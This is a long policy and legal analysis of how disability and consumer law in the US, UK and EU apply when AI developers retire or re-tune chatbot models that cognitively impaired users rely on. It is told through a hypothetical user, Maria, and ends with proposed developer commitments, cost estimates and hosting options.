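Federal law makes it harder still for Maria to demand the old model. A business doesn't have to change its inventory to include special goods for disabled people. The Justice Department explains in Corada's *28 CFR Part 36, Appendix C* (1991) that a bookstore must let disabled customers in and serve them but doesn't have to stock Braille books. A federal court applied the same idea to a film rental company in a case described in Law Journal Newsletters' *Jancik v. Redbox Automated Retail* (2014). It held that Title III requires equal access, "not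 equally valuable goods and services". OpenAI could argue that GPT-5.6 is a product it no longer stocks.

The other rule, reproduced in ILRU's *Public Accommodations*, is that a business need not provide personal devices such as wheelchairs, prescription glasses or hearing aids. This complicates Maria's argument, because the more convincingly she shows that the assistant is her cognitive prosthesis, the more it resembles a personal device. She could reply that OpenAI already sells the assistant to everyone and that she is asking only about the terms on which the company withdraws a version.

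That reply is stronger if Maria asks for more time. A retirement schedule is more plausibly a policy than a product, and OpenAI let some business customers keep GPT-4o for seven weeks longer than ordinary subscribers. OpenAI would struggle to show that giving Maria seven more weeks would fundamentally alter ChatGPT.

Maria's best claim under Title III is probably for help understanding the change. Businesses must provide communication aids unless these would fundamentally alter the service or impose an undue burden. The Mid-Atlantic ADA Center gives the example of a county that may need to help a person with a mental disability complete a long application, even though other applicants do it alone. Different rules apply to counties, but the help Maria needs is similar. A plain notice repeated over several mornings, or a person to call, would cost OpenAI little and would not require it to change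 its models.

Title III would also limit how a developer could protect itself. A developer that banned people with brain injuries from using the assistant would be screening out disabled customers, which is illegal unless the ban is necessary to provide the service. It couldn't charge disabled users extra for a modification that the law required. It also couldn't force Maria into a simplified mode, because the U.S. Code lets a disabled person refuse an accommodation.

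Even if she won under Title III, she would receive no damages, because private plaintiffs can generally win only a court order and legal fees. The order would help only if it came while the old model was still running. If she had only a month's notice, she would need an emergency order from a judge who had no precedent to follow.

### The disparate-impact claim

A neutral policy has a disparate impact if it burdens one group much more than others. Duchesne and Xu argue that routing burdened disabled users in this way, and call their survey "strong evidence of disparate impact" under the ADA. #Keep4o Community (2026), a case file by the campaign to restore GPT-4o, states as fact that both routing and removal meet the legal test. Both sources rely mainly on the 20-point gap between the shares of users with and without conditions who reported losing support because of routing.

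The claim has some basis in the law. Title III bans methods of administration "that have the effect of discriminating on the basis of disability", so Maria wouldn't have to prove that OpenAI meant to harm her. But she would have to show more than a difference between two groups.

*Alexander v. Choate*, a 1985 Supreme Court case, shows why. Tennessee had limited its Medicaid coverage to 14 days in hospital a year. About 27% of disabled hospital patients in the program had needed more than that, compared with 8% of other patients. The gap was almost exactly the size of the one in the survey, and it came from patient data instead of volunteers at a protest. The Court upheld the limit anyway, because disabled patients still had meaningful access to the same benefit as everyone else. The Court applied an older disability law, so the decision doesn't settle what Title III requires, but OpenAI would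 certainly cite it.

The survey has other weaknesses as evidence in court. The 20-point gap concerns routing, so it can't show that retirement had a disparate impact. Duchesne and Xu acknowledge that some respondents with conditions may not meet the ADA's definition of disability, which requires an impairment that substantially limits a major life activity.

OpenAI would also defend routing as a safety measure. In housing law, where disparate impact is better established, plaintiffs have to trace the harm to a specific policy, and they lose if the defendant shows a valid justification, according to *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (Banks, Charles and colleagues, 2026). A court taking the same approach would ask whether narrower triggers could protect people in danger without disrupting everyone else.

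*Open Source GPT-4o*, an online petition by Jacqui Damore, urges supporters to file complaints with the Justice Department. The department is unlikely to pursue a novel disparate-impact case about a chatbot now. Banks and colleagues describe a 2025 executive order that told federal agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability as far as possible, and a Justice Department rule that removed it from regulations on federally funded programs. These measures mostly concern race and employment, and they can't change the text of the ADA.

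The petition also relies on Section 508, which requires federal agencies to make their own technology accessible. Section 508 doesn't apply to a subscription that OpenAI sells to Maria.

The campaigners' figures are a good reason for OpenAI to investigate, but they are far from proving a violation, and no court appears to have considered them.

### When the assistant is a workplace accommodation

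Title I of the ADA separately requires employers to provide reasonable accommodations that let a disabled employee do the essential parts of a job, unless these would cause undue hardship. Accommodations can include software. The law firm King & Siegel describes a federal suit alleging that American Airlines failed to enable an employee to use screen-reader software, kept her on unpaid leave for four years and then fired her.

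*Cedeno v. Walt Disney World Parks and Resorts* is the first lawsuit about whether an AI tool can be a reasonable accommodation, according to Maynard Nexsen's *Use of AI Tools as a Reasonable Accommodation?*. Angeliz Bruno Cedeno, a security worker at Disney World, has light sensitivity and astigmatism, and her doctor prescribed Meta smart glasses. She wore them at work until June 2025, when a manager objected. She alleges that Disney offered her a transfer or medical leave, according to HCAMag's *Disney faces lawsuit over worker's prescription smart glasses accommodation*. She also alleges that a vice president confirmed that no policy prohibited the glasses, but that other managers banned them with immediate effect about a week later.

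She sued on October 23, 2025. Maynard Nexsen described the case as in its early stages, and there appears to have been no ruling on the accommodation question since. Her impairment is visual, and the dispute is over whether she may use a tool, not over a maker's changes to one, so a decision in her favor would help Maria only indirectly.

Suppose Maria had an office job and her employer let her use ChatGPT to divide her work into steps. Her employer couldn't stop OpenAI from retiring the model. But if she could no longer do her job, the employer would have to work with her to find another accommodation, such as practice time with the new model or help from a colleague. An employer with its own software might also use the API to keep a model snapshot for longer than ChatGPT does. Maria would thus have a clearer legal claim to help at work than at home, but the claim would be against her employer,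 which didn't retire the model.

### Disability law outside the United States

The UK's Equality Act 2010 would suit Maria better. It covers services to the public, whether free or paid, and doesn't require them to have a physical location. Its duty to make reasonable adjustments is anticipatory, so a service provider must consider in advance what disabled people are likely to need. The provider can't wait for Maria to discover the problem, connect it to the update and write to customer support.

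Under the Act, Maria could argue that a 30-day retirement schedule puts people with memory impairments at a substantial disadvantage, meaning more than a minor one. If a court agreed, the developer would have to take reasonable steps to avoid that disadvantage, such as a longer overlap between models, and couldn't charge her for them. But it wouldn't have to change the fundamental nature of its service, and the court could consider cost when deciding which steps were reasonable. No British court appears to have applied the duty to the retirement of an AI model, and Maria might first have to show that the Act applies to a company based abroad.

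The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities is broader but harder for Maria to use. Countries that join it agree to promote assistive technology, to ensure that private companies serving the public consider accessibility, and to support disabled people in making their own decisions. These obligations bind governments, so she couldn't sue OpenAI for breaking them. The UK and the EU have joined. The United States signed the convention in 2009 but has never ratified it.

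The European Accessibility Act has applied since June 28, 2025, to a fixed list of products and services, including smartphones, e-books, consumer banking and online shopping. General-purpose assistants aren't on the list. The pages where Maria buys a subscription probably count as online shopping, so the company would have to make those accessible. The Act mainly concerns whether people can operate a service, so even if it covered the assistant itself, an assistant with large buttons and simple menus could meet its requirements and still change how it behaves every few months.

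The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to disability, if this distorts the person's behavior in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Retiring a model may harm a cognitively impaired user who depends on it, but it doesn't exploit her disability. The ban would be more relevant if an assistant used her forgetfulness to sell her the same expensive upgrade repeatedly.

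### Article 19 of the EU Digital Content Directive

The most specific rules come from consumer law. Article 19 of *Directive (EU) 2019/770 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), known as the Digital Content Directive, limits how a company may change a digital service during a contract. The directive covers online software, which should include ChatGPT. It also protects people who provide personal data instead of money, so it could apply to a free user whose conversations the company uses for more than running the service.

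The Directive requires a service to match the contract and what consumers can reasonably expect, which it calls conformity. *Modifications on the digital content or digital service by the trader*, a 2021 law article, distinguishes changes that restore or maintain conformity from those a company makes at its own discretion. Article 19 covers only discretionary changes. A patch that stops an assistant from encouraging delusions would probably count as maintaining conformity, so the company wouldn't have to wait before releasing it.

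For a discretionary change, the rules work like this:

1. The contract must allow the change and give a valid reason for it. Examples include adapting to new technology, serving more users and other important operational reasons. A clause that lets the company change anything whenever it likes gives no reason, so it probably isn't enough.
2. The change must not cost the consumer anything extra.
3. The company must tell her about the change clearly and comprehensibly, even if it does her no harm.
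4. If the change makes the service worse for her in more than a minor way, the company must also tell her reasonably far in advance. It has to use something she can keep, such as paper or email, and explain what will change, when, and that she may leave.
5. She may then end the contract free of charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever is later. If Maria lived in Spain and lost GPT-5.6 on December 23, she would have until January 22.
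6. She loses this right to leave if the company lets her keep the unmodified service at no extra cost and in conformity.

An email is more useful to Maria than a pop-up, because her sister can find it weeks later. Maria may need more than the 30 days to realize that the assistant is why her mornings have been going badly.

#### How bad is a "minor" harm?

Maria's rights in the fourth and fifth steps depend on whether the change harms her more than slightly. According to the Directive's introduction, the harm should be "objectively ascertained" from the purpose of the service and the features that are normal for services of its type. If most people find the new model better, the company can argue that it caused no harm and owed her only a clear announcement.

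She would have two replies. First, the Directive includes accessibility and continuity among the qualities that consumers may reasonably expect of a service, so a court could give weight to what disabled users lose. But the comparison is with other services of the same type, and every major assistant changes its models often. Second, if she told the company when she signed up that she needed single steps because of her memory, and the company accepted this, then the service has to suit that purpose. A small firm that sells a memory app might well accept, but OpenAI's sign-up page gives her no way to tell anyone at the company.

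EU law on unfair commercial practices takes more account of impairment. When a company can foresee that a practice will mislead a clearly identifiable group because of a mental infirmity, courts judge the practice from the viewpoint of an average member of that group. This standard could help Maria challenge a misleading notice, but not the retirement itself.

#### Re-tuning, routing and retirement

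| Change | Does Article 19 apply? | Maria's main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Re-tuning | Probably, if the new behavior goes beyond upkeep | The company may call it upkeep, and she can't see what it changed |
| Routing | Probably when the company introduces it, but not each time it switches models | She has to show that the service got worse, not just one reply |
| Retirement | Almost certainly, if her contract continues with another model | The company can argue that the replacement is better |

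These answers are untested, since no court appears to have applied Article 19 to a change of AI model. Routing is especially uncertain because, if the contract describes the service as choosing a model for each message, Maria may have agreed to switches.

The exception in the sixth step would not have covered GPT-4o's final retirement. The model's API versions remained available for the time being, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models*, but the API is a separate product with its own charges, and Maria would have needed a programmer to use it. The paid "legacy tier" that #Keep4o Community proposes wouldn't qualify either, because the exception requires the old version to cost nothing extra. A company could still offer such a tier, but users who declined it would keep any right they had to leave.

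Article 19 of the Directive doesn't apply when the two sides conclude a new contract, for instance because the company has released a new version. A developer might therefore try to avoid the article by asking Maria to accept a new contract with each model. Closing a companion app completely is probably not a modification either, because nothing remains to modify. However, under other EU rules, a clause that lets a company end an open-ended contract without reasonable notice may be unfair.

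#### What Maria could recover

If Maria ends her contract, she should get a refund for the remaining period she has paid for. She can also ask for the material she created, such as her conversations, in a common machine-readable format. She could give this material to another assistant, which might learn some of her preferences from it.

If the company broke the rules and the service no longer conforms, she can demand a fix, which in theory could mean restoring the old model. The company may refuse if this is impossible or disproportionately expensive, in which case she can get a lower price or end the contract. ECC Finland's *Digital content and services* notes that compensation for further harm depends on national law. Such harm could include a late fee she was charged because she never opened the bank's letter.

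When a small firm sells Maria an app built on OpenAI's model, the firm is normally the one responsible to her under the Directive. It can then try to recover its losses from its suppliers under national law.

Maria would probably never bring a case herself, but the Directive lets organizations with a legitimate interest in protecting consumers start proceedings. A consumer group could therefore challenge how a company retires models on behalf of everyone affected. This is probably the most promising legal route in Europe because it doesn't require a person with memory loss to notice a breach, gather evidence and meet a deadline.

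### Has anyone sued over a withdrawn model?

States and private plaintiffs sued OpenAI repeatedly in 2026, but apparently not over the loss of a model. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed separate suits on October 14, and that many of their claims resemble those Meta settled in August. Texas accuses OpenAI of breaking consumer protection laws with a chatbot that gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. Michael Lines's suit also concerns what ChatGPT told him. These cases give OpenAI a reason to withdraw risky models faster.

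California's 2025 law on AI companions requires companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and to disclose that a companion is artificial when a reasonable person might think it was human. It doesn't regulate how a company shuts a companion down. No U.S., UK or EU regulator appears to have issued guidance on retiring a model that disabled people rely on.

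U.S. consumer law might still help if a company misled people about how long a model would last. #Keep4o Community reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on camera in October 2025, "We have no plans to sunset 4o", and promised "plenty of notice" if that changed. About three months later, OpenAI gave 15 days' notice. The first statement may have been true, since OpenAI could have changed its plans after October. The promise of notice is a better basis for a claim, though "plenty" is vague, and many state laws would require a customer to show that she lost money because she relied on the promise. A promise that specified a minimum number of days' notice would be much easier for users to enforce.

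## Which commitments could developers make?

Developers could make eight commitments that would help cognitively impaired users through a change of model. OpenAI and Anthropic already do something like most of these, but usually for business customers or for one popular model. Keeping an old model available is expensive, while notices, saved instructions and a person to call cost much less. A developer could start with those three before anyone knows how many people like Maria there are.

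### What developers promise now

OpenAI promises API customers at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, and at least three months for specialized variants, unless safety or compliance requires it to move faster. Customers' software can look up the shutdown date.

ChatGPT subscribers don't appear to have any guaranteed minimum. On September 16, OpenAI gave 28 days' notice that GPT-5.5 would leave ChatGPT on October 14, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI GPT-5.5模型10月14日下线* (2026). OpenAI suggested GPT-5.6 Sol as one replacement for people who used GPT-5.5 in Codex, its programming tool. If Maria had switched to GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT on October 14, she would have lost it too after 70 days.

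OpenAI has also treated API customers less generously lately. On October 14, it told them it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027. That is three months' notice, half of OpenAI's own minimum unless it counts these models as specialized variants. In August, OpenAI promised "as much notice as reasonably possible" if it had to retire a model early for safety reasons, but its November policy omitted that promise.

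Large organizations have more options than individuals. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* explains how an administrator can turn on older models for a whole workspace during a transition. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes OpenAI's announcements, lists exceptions to the December 23 retirement. GPT-5.6 Sol will stay available through a service called Daybreak Blue, and workspaces that run their models in the United Arab Emirates will keep GPT-5.6 Terra for now. OpenAI can evidently make exceptions, though it has not announced one for disability.

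Anthropic promises API customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. It also publishes an earliest possible retirement date for each active model. In early 2026, for example, it listed Claude Opus 4.6 as retiring "not sooner than February 5, 2027". Actual notice has ranged from 60 days for Claude Haiku 3 to 189 days for Claude Opus 3.

Anthropic has also promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. Maria can't use a model whose weights are only in storage, but Anthropic could bring it back.

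Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It retired the model on January 5, 2026, but kept it available to all paying users of its app and to API customers who ask for it. Anthropic chose Opus 3 because many users loved it and researchers found it interesting, and it has made no similar promise for other models. A less popular or less interesting model might not have been kept available, even if people relied on it for tasks such as opening their mail.

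For users who have to switch models, Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* recommends trying newer models early and comparing them side by side. Anthropic interviews its models before retiring them, and this advice originated in its interview with Claude Sonnet 3.6, whose answers included a request for more support for users. Anthropic could also interview users who depended on the model and keep their answers in the same report as the model's.

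Microsoft and Google, which sell AI models to businesses through their cloud services, have also published expected retirement dates for those models. In 2025, these dates were often a year or more after release. Neither company appears to promise users of its consumer assistant a minimum notice period before retiring a model.

### The eight commitments

A commitment is of little use to Maria if nobody can tell whether the developer has kept it. Sam Altman's promise of "plenty of notice" for GPT-4o, which he also made in August 2025 according to 9to5Mac, had that weakness. Each commitment below therefore comes with a test an outsider could apply. Below, "the panel" means the group of cognitively impaired testers proposed earlier.

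| Commitment | Main cost | Test of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers get as much notice as API customers | Running old models for longer | Count the days from the first notice to consumers until access ends |
| A plain notice goes to the user and a supporter she chooses | Writing, testing and repeating it | A day later, at least 80% of panel members or their supporters can say what will change and when |
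| The user can choose a fixed version with a stated end date | Separate upkeep for each version | An auditor compares the version in use each week with the developer's release records |
| Old and new models overlap, and the user can go back | Running two models at once | Panel members can return in one step, with memories and conversations intact |
| The developer tests for regressions before release | Paying the panel, and some delay | The developer sets the pass mark before testing and publishes it with the results |
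| Memory and instructions are portable | Building tools to export and import them | A new model follows the exported instructions in repeated trials |
| Users can register their reliance without a diagnosis | Staff and data protection | Panel members can register within five minutes, and an auditor finds no other use of the data |
| Users get an explanation and help after an urgent safety change | Staff on call | Registered users hear within a day and get a follow-up within a month |

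#### Notice

OpenAI could give Maria the six months' notice it promises API customers, but only if it kept models in ChatGPT longer. It could publish a model's earliest possible retirement date on the day of release, as Anthropic does for its API, and confirm the exact date six months ahead.

A developer could show everyone a brief announcement of a model change and send a fuller, repeated version only to people who ask for it. This responds to an objection developers may raise, that most people don't care which model answers and early warnings would alarm them for no reason. Maria could forget a single message on the day it arrives, so repetition matters more for her than how early the notice comes.

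OpenAI's current help pages would be a poor guide to the wording. In June, its page on legacy models still listed GPT-4o as available, just below a notice that it was gone. In early December, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* stated that "older selectable models are not being retired by this rollout". This may be strictly true, because OpenAI announced the retirement of GPT-5.6 separately. But the page didn't mention December 23, and Maria's sister would have thought GPT-5.6 was safe if she had read only that page.

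Maria needs a notice closer to this: "On May 23, your assistant will change. You can try the new one now. We have told your sister too." The developer would tell her sister the date but share nothing from Maria's conversations, and Maria could choose another supporter if her sister pressed her to switch early.

#### A version that stays the same

ChatGPT already lets some paying users stay on GPT-5.6 by choosing GPT-5.6 Sol instead of "Latest", which moves them to each new model as it arrives. Free users can't select Sol.

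But choosing a model by name doesn't keep its behavior the same. On August 6, 28 days after releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI re-tuned the version in ChatGPT to give "more focused answers" (*Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026). Those answers might suit Maria, but they could also drop the reassuring phrase she takes as her cue to get up and act. A fixed version would need to keep the same weights and system instructions, and have a fixed fallback model for days when she reaches her usage limit.

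OpenAI has shown that it can re-tune a model for some users and not others. On October 29, it made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for free users, and for paying users who had reached their message limits. According to Releasebot, the main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans stayed the same.

A model version that never changes keeps its mistakes. Its information about medicines goes out of date, and attackers have more time to find ways around its safeguards. The developer should therefore reserve the right to fix safety and security problems, and should list each fix publicly. It should also let the model look up facts that may have changed.

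During the overlap, Maria should be able to try the new model and return to the old one. OpenAI has run overlaps before, such as when it kept o3 available for 90 days after announcing its retirement from ChatGPT. But OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that when GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT in March, existing conversations continued automatically on newer models, and by then users could not go back. A better default would leave Maria's conversations on the old model until she moves them or the end date arrives.

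Having two models may confuse Maria, since she could forget which one she is using and blame the wrong one for a bad morning. Showing the model's name on screen would help her sister more than it would help Maria. Using one model for two weeks at a time would probably be best, so that she doesn't have to guess each morning how the assistant will behave.

#### Tests before release

OpenAI advises API customers to "run representative requests against both models" and compare the results before changing models. It could make the same comparison for cognitively impaired users of ChatGPT, using the tests and the panel described earlier.

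Ordinary checks can miss changes to a model's behavior. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time on two settings because users seemed to prefer faster replies. It accidentally shortened Extended, the most careful setting, as well, and didn't restore it until February 4. Comparing every setting before release would probably have caught the mistake.

Monitoring after release can be much quicker. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a new snapshot of o4-mini less than a week after releasing it, because automated tools had found an increase in replies with content flags. Those tools wouldn't detect that Maria had stopped opening her mail. With her permission, the developer could count how often she abandons a task halfway or asks for the same step again, and look for a jump after an update.

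The panel would be cheap. If 40 members each spent ten hours on a release at $50 an hour, the developer would pay them $20,000. Recruiting and supporting them would cost more, and the delay might too. A company may also fear that lawyers would quote its published failures. That is a real disincentive, but a company that had found and fixed a failure would usually be in a better position than one that had never looked for failures.

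Small firms that build on OpenAI's models need tests too, but OpenAI scheduled its testing service, Evals, to shut down on November 30 and directed customers to another product, Promptfoo. Model developers could publish a free set of test conversations about memory support so that each small firm doesn't have to write its own.

#### Memory and instructions

Maria's main difficulty with saved instructions is that she never wrote any. For users who can't describe what they like, Anthropic suggests asking Claude to review conversations they have appreciated and write instructions for itself based on them.

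The old model might describe its own behavior badly. It could write "be patient and supportive" when Maria relies on it stopping after one step. Her sister should check the draft against real conversations while the old model is still available. They could save a few typical exchanges with the instructions, to give the new model examples and to test whether it follows the instructions as intended.

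Anthropic concedes that its strategies "can only go so far" toward reproducing a particular model. Portability could also create a privacy risk, because a file that contains Maria's routine might reveal her diagnosis and her bank. The developer could split the export into two files, one describing how to answer her and one containing facts about her life. She could then try a competitor's assistant using only the first file.

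#### Registering reliance

To register, Maria would need to answer only one question: "Would you have trouble with an everyday task if this assistant changed?" If she said yes, she would get repeated notices, an invitation to try the new model early, and a person to contact. Britain's energy companies run their priority registers similarly, largely on trust. Anthropic asks API customers to apply for access to Claude Opus 3 and says it intends "to grant access liberally".

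Some people would register just to keep a model they like. That does little harm if registration brings only notices and help, which cost little per person. Extra time with the old model is more expensive, so before granting it, the developer could ask which task the user can't do with the new model and try to fix the problem. Some people who could manage without extra time would still get it, but a stricter check would mostly exclude people who have trouble with forms.

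The register would also help to estimate how many people depend on a specific model, which is the biggest gap in the evidence. It would undercount them, since many would never hear of it. To persuade people to join, the developer should promise not to use their answers for advertising, pricing or training, and to delete them on request.

#### After an urgent change

When a danger forces a developer to change a model without advance notice, Maria needs to know what changed, whether earlier answers may have been wrong and what to do now. The developer might write, "The assistant gave some wrong answers about missed pills in March. If you asked about this, call your pharmacist." The developer should also offer a person she can call.

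Companies are often reluctant to explain a safety problem because the explanation could help people exploit it or sue over it. The message about missed pills wouldn't help an attacker, and if the details are dangerous, the developer can leave them out and still tell Maria what to do. Lawsuits are a more serious deterrent, but staying silent about a known error could lead to worse ones.

### What would it cost?

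Suppose a developer runs an old model on eight GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing for AI models, rented at $2.50 an hour each. Running them all year costs 8 × $2.50 × 8,760 hours, or $175,200. The cost is nearly the same for ten users as for a thousand, because the chips have to keep the model's weights in memory even when nobody is using it. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models.

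The developer would have costs beyond the hardware. It would need a second server so that Maria wouldn't lose her assistant whenever the first one failed. The other figures below are rough guesses.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Two servers with eight GPUs each | $350,400 |
| Maintenance | Half the time of an engineer who costs $300,000 | $150,000 |
| Security | Outside testing and fixes | $50,000 |
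| User support | One part-time employee | $50,000 |
| Liability | Insurance or a reserve for claims | $100,000 |
| Total | | $700,400 |

The cost per person depends mostly on how many people share the servers. It would be about $3,500 a year for each of 200 users, or $70 for each of 10,000 if two servers could handle them all. If 10,000 people each sent 20 requests a day, all within the same 12 hours, the servers would receive an average of almost five requests a second. Two servers might handle that for a small model but not for a large one.

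Outsiders can't check these figures because developers of closed models don't disclose what hardware the models need. If the old model needed ten times as many GPUs, the total would be about $3.9 million, or $385 for each of 10,000 users. The liability figure is even less certain, since a single lawsuit over a death could cost far more than $100,000.

A general rule that companies keep every model available longer would add substantial costs. The average number of models a company runs at once is the number it releases per year times the number of years each one lasts. A company that releases four models a year and keeps each for 167 days, as long as GPT-5.6 will have lasted in ChatGPT, runs about 1.8 at a time. If it kept each for 318 days, it would run about 3.5. Its computing bill wouldn't double, because most people would still use the newest model, but it would have nearly twice as many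 models to maintain and secure.

Models removed from ChatGPT are often still available elsewhere. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but will keep two snapshots of it in the API until January 14, 2027. GPT-5.6 Sol is also still in the API, and as of November OpenAI had not listed a shutdown date for it. If OpenAI treats it as generally available and gives its usual six months' notice, API customers will have it until at least June 2027.

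In such cases, the developer would pay for additional use of a model it already runs, which is cheaper than keeping one running for Maria alone. The saving would be smaller if the ChatGPT and API versions had different weights, which is possible because OpenAI re-tuned GPT-5.6 Sol for ChatGPT in August.

OpenAI also says that some API customers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by buying reserved computing power through its sales team. A hospital or a large charity could perhaps afford this, but Maria couldn't. Spreading the cost across all subscribers would be fairer than charging only the people who need the old model. Even at the $3.9 million estimate, ten million subscribers would each pay about 39 cents a year.

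### Who should do what?

The model developer has to give notice, keep versions fixed, test new ones and preserve the weights, because nobody else can. It should also recommend the same replacement model to other companies throughout a notice period. In August, OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement for GPT-5 in the API, but by November it was recommending GPT-6.1 Sol. A small firm could have spent the autumn testing GPT-5.6 Sol with brain injury survivors, and by November the recommended replacement would have been a model the firm had never tried.

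The app maker knows its users best, so before it switches models, it should check that they can still do their tasks with the new one. It should avoid preview models, which OpenAI may withdraw with as little as two weeks' notice. It can have its software read the shutdown date from the API and start sending users warnings on a schedule, so that an employee doesn't have to remember to send them.

An app maker that trains its own variant of a model also risks losing that variant, because OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models along with the models they came from. From January 6, 2027, OpenAI will stop letting existing customers train new ones through its self-service platform. A firm that had trained a model to give instructions one step at a time might therefore be unable to repeat the training on that model's successor. The firm should keep its training examples and test them with another supplier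 before it has to switch.

An employer that provides ChatGPT as an accommodation may be able to delay a model change, since administrators of large workspaces can turn on older models. It should ask the employee before turning off the older model she relies on, and have another way to support her if that model is withdrawn early.

A health service could provide the retraining, but it couldn't easily keep up with the current pace of releases. If Maria needed five therapy sessions after each of three changes a year, she would use 15 sessions just to stay where she was. The developer should make fewer disruptive changes instead of relying on therapists to retrain users.

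If Maria pays OpenAI directly, has no job and has never mentioned the assistant to a clinician, only OpenAI can contact her. The company that holds her account should therefore take calls from her or her sister, even if someone else has to fix the problem. If she uses a small firm's app, that firm should take the call and report technical faults to the model developer. Otherwise, each company could tell her the other was responsible.

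### Could Maria run the model herself?

Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it. OpenAI did this in August 2025 with gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, and the smaller one can run on a good home computer. No company can retire or re-tune a copy on Maria's computer, which is a considerable advantage for someone who depends on unchanging behavior.

Both models handle only text, so to talk with her own copy, Maria would need separate software to turn her speech into text and read the replies aloud. She would also need someone to repair the computer, install security fixes and back up her memories. A hosted assistant's safety team may improve how it responds to a suicidal user, but Maria's copy wouldn't benefit unless someone updated it, and the update might change the behavior she wanted to preserve.

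An open-weight model also might not behave like the model Maria lost, and she would have to learn to use it, as she would a new version of ChatGPT. Local hosting therefore makes most sense for people who start with an open-weight model, or who expect to use the same one for many years and have reliable technical help. Moving Maria to an open-weight model in the last week before a model's retirement would combine two difficult changes.

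Developers could publish the weights of closed models when they retire them, which would preserve the behavior itself. The objections are serious, because anyone could remove the safeguards, competitors could study the model, and the developer could never withdraw the weights. If a company had retired a model because it encouraged delusions, publishing its weights would make that danger permanent.

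A safer arrangement would be for the developer to license the old model to a hospital network or disability organization, which would host it for registered users. The host would need money, engineers and a way to handle emergencies, and it would take on some of the liability. It could reasonably refuse to host a model that it couldn't make safe.

Anthropic promises to keep its models' weights for at least the company's lifetime, but Maria would most need another host if the company closed. A developer could deposit the weights with a trusted third party in advance, along with the system instructions and enough money to run the model for six months. Maria would still have to move, but she would have time to do it.

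### Six months with Maria

If OpenAI had adopted all eight commitments by November 23, 2026, when it announced the retirement of GPT-5.6, and had set the retirement date for May 23, 2027, Maria would have had the model in ChatGPT for up to 318 days instead of 167.

She registered in the autumn, when her sister read her the question about everyday tasks. On November 23, they both get the notice. Each morning for the next five days, the assistant mentions one fact about the change before it asks what is worrying her. By mid-December she has forgotten the change, so the assistant brings it up again once a month. Her sister has put the date in her calendar.

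In December, they ask the old model to write down how it helps Maria. The model writes that it is warm and encouraging. Her sister reads a week of conversations, sees that Maria gets up whenever a reply ends after one instruction, and rewrites the draft: "Give one action, then stop. If I repeat a question, answer it as if it were new." They save five ordinary exchanges as examples.

In January, Maria's sister records two weeks of mornings with GPT-5.6, in which Maria finishes 16 of 20 tasks. In February, Maria uses the new model for two weeks and finishes 11 of 20. With so few tasks, the difference could be chance, but the notes describe the same problem in four of the nine failures. The assistant had put two actions in one sentence, telling Maria to find a letter and have her account number ready, and she had looked for the number and forgotten the letter.

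Maria returns to GPT-5.6 in one step and finds her memories and conversations still there. Her sister calls the support line and, with Maria's permission, sends the four exchanges. OpenAI finds the same problem in conversations from its panel, corrects how the new model follows such instructions and adds the case to its tests.

Suppose OpenAI also discovers in March that GPT-5.6 sometimes tells people to take a second dose of medicine. The company blocks those answers the same day and sends Maria and her sister a message saying that Maria should ask her pharmacist about missed pills. The rest of the model keeps working, so Maria doesn't lose her help with the mail two months early.

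She tries the corrected model in April, with two visits from her therapist, and finishes 15 of 20 tasks. She decides to stay with it. She can still switch back to the earlier model for the next few weeks, and she does so on one bad morning.

OpenAI removes GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT on May 23. A month later, someone from OpenAI calls Maria, who agreed to the call when she registered, and asks whether she is still opening her mail and taking her pills. She says yes, but her sister has found three unopened letters in a drawer. GPT-5.6 is still available through the API, so OpenAI gives Maria access to it for another three months while her therapist works with her on the mail.
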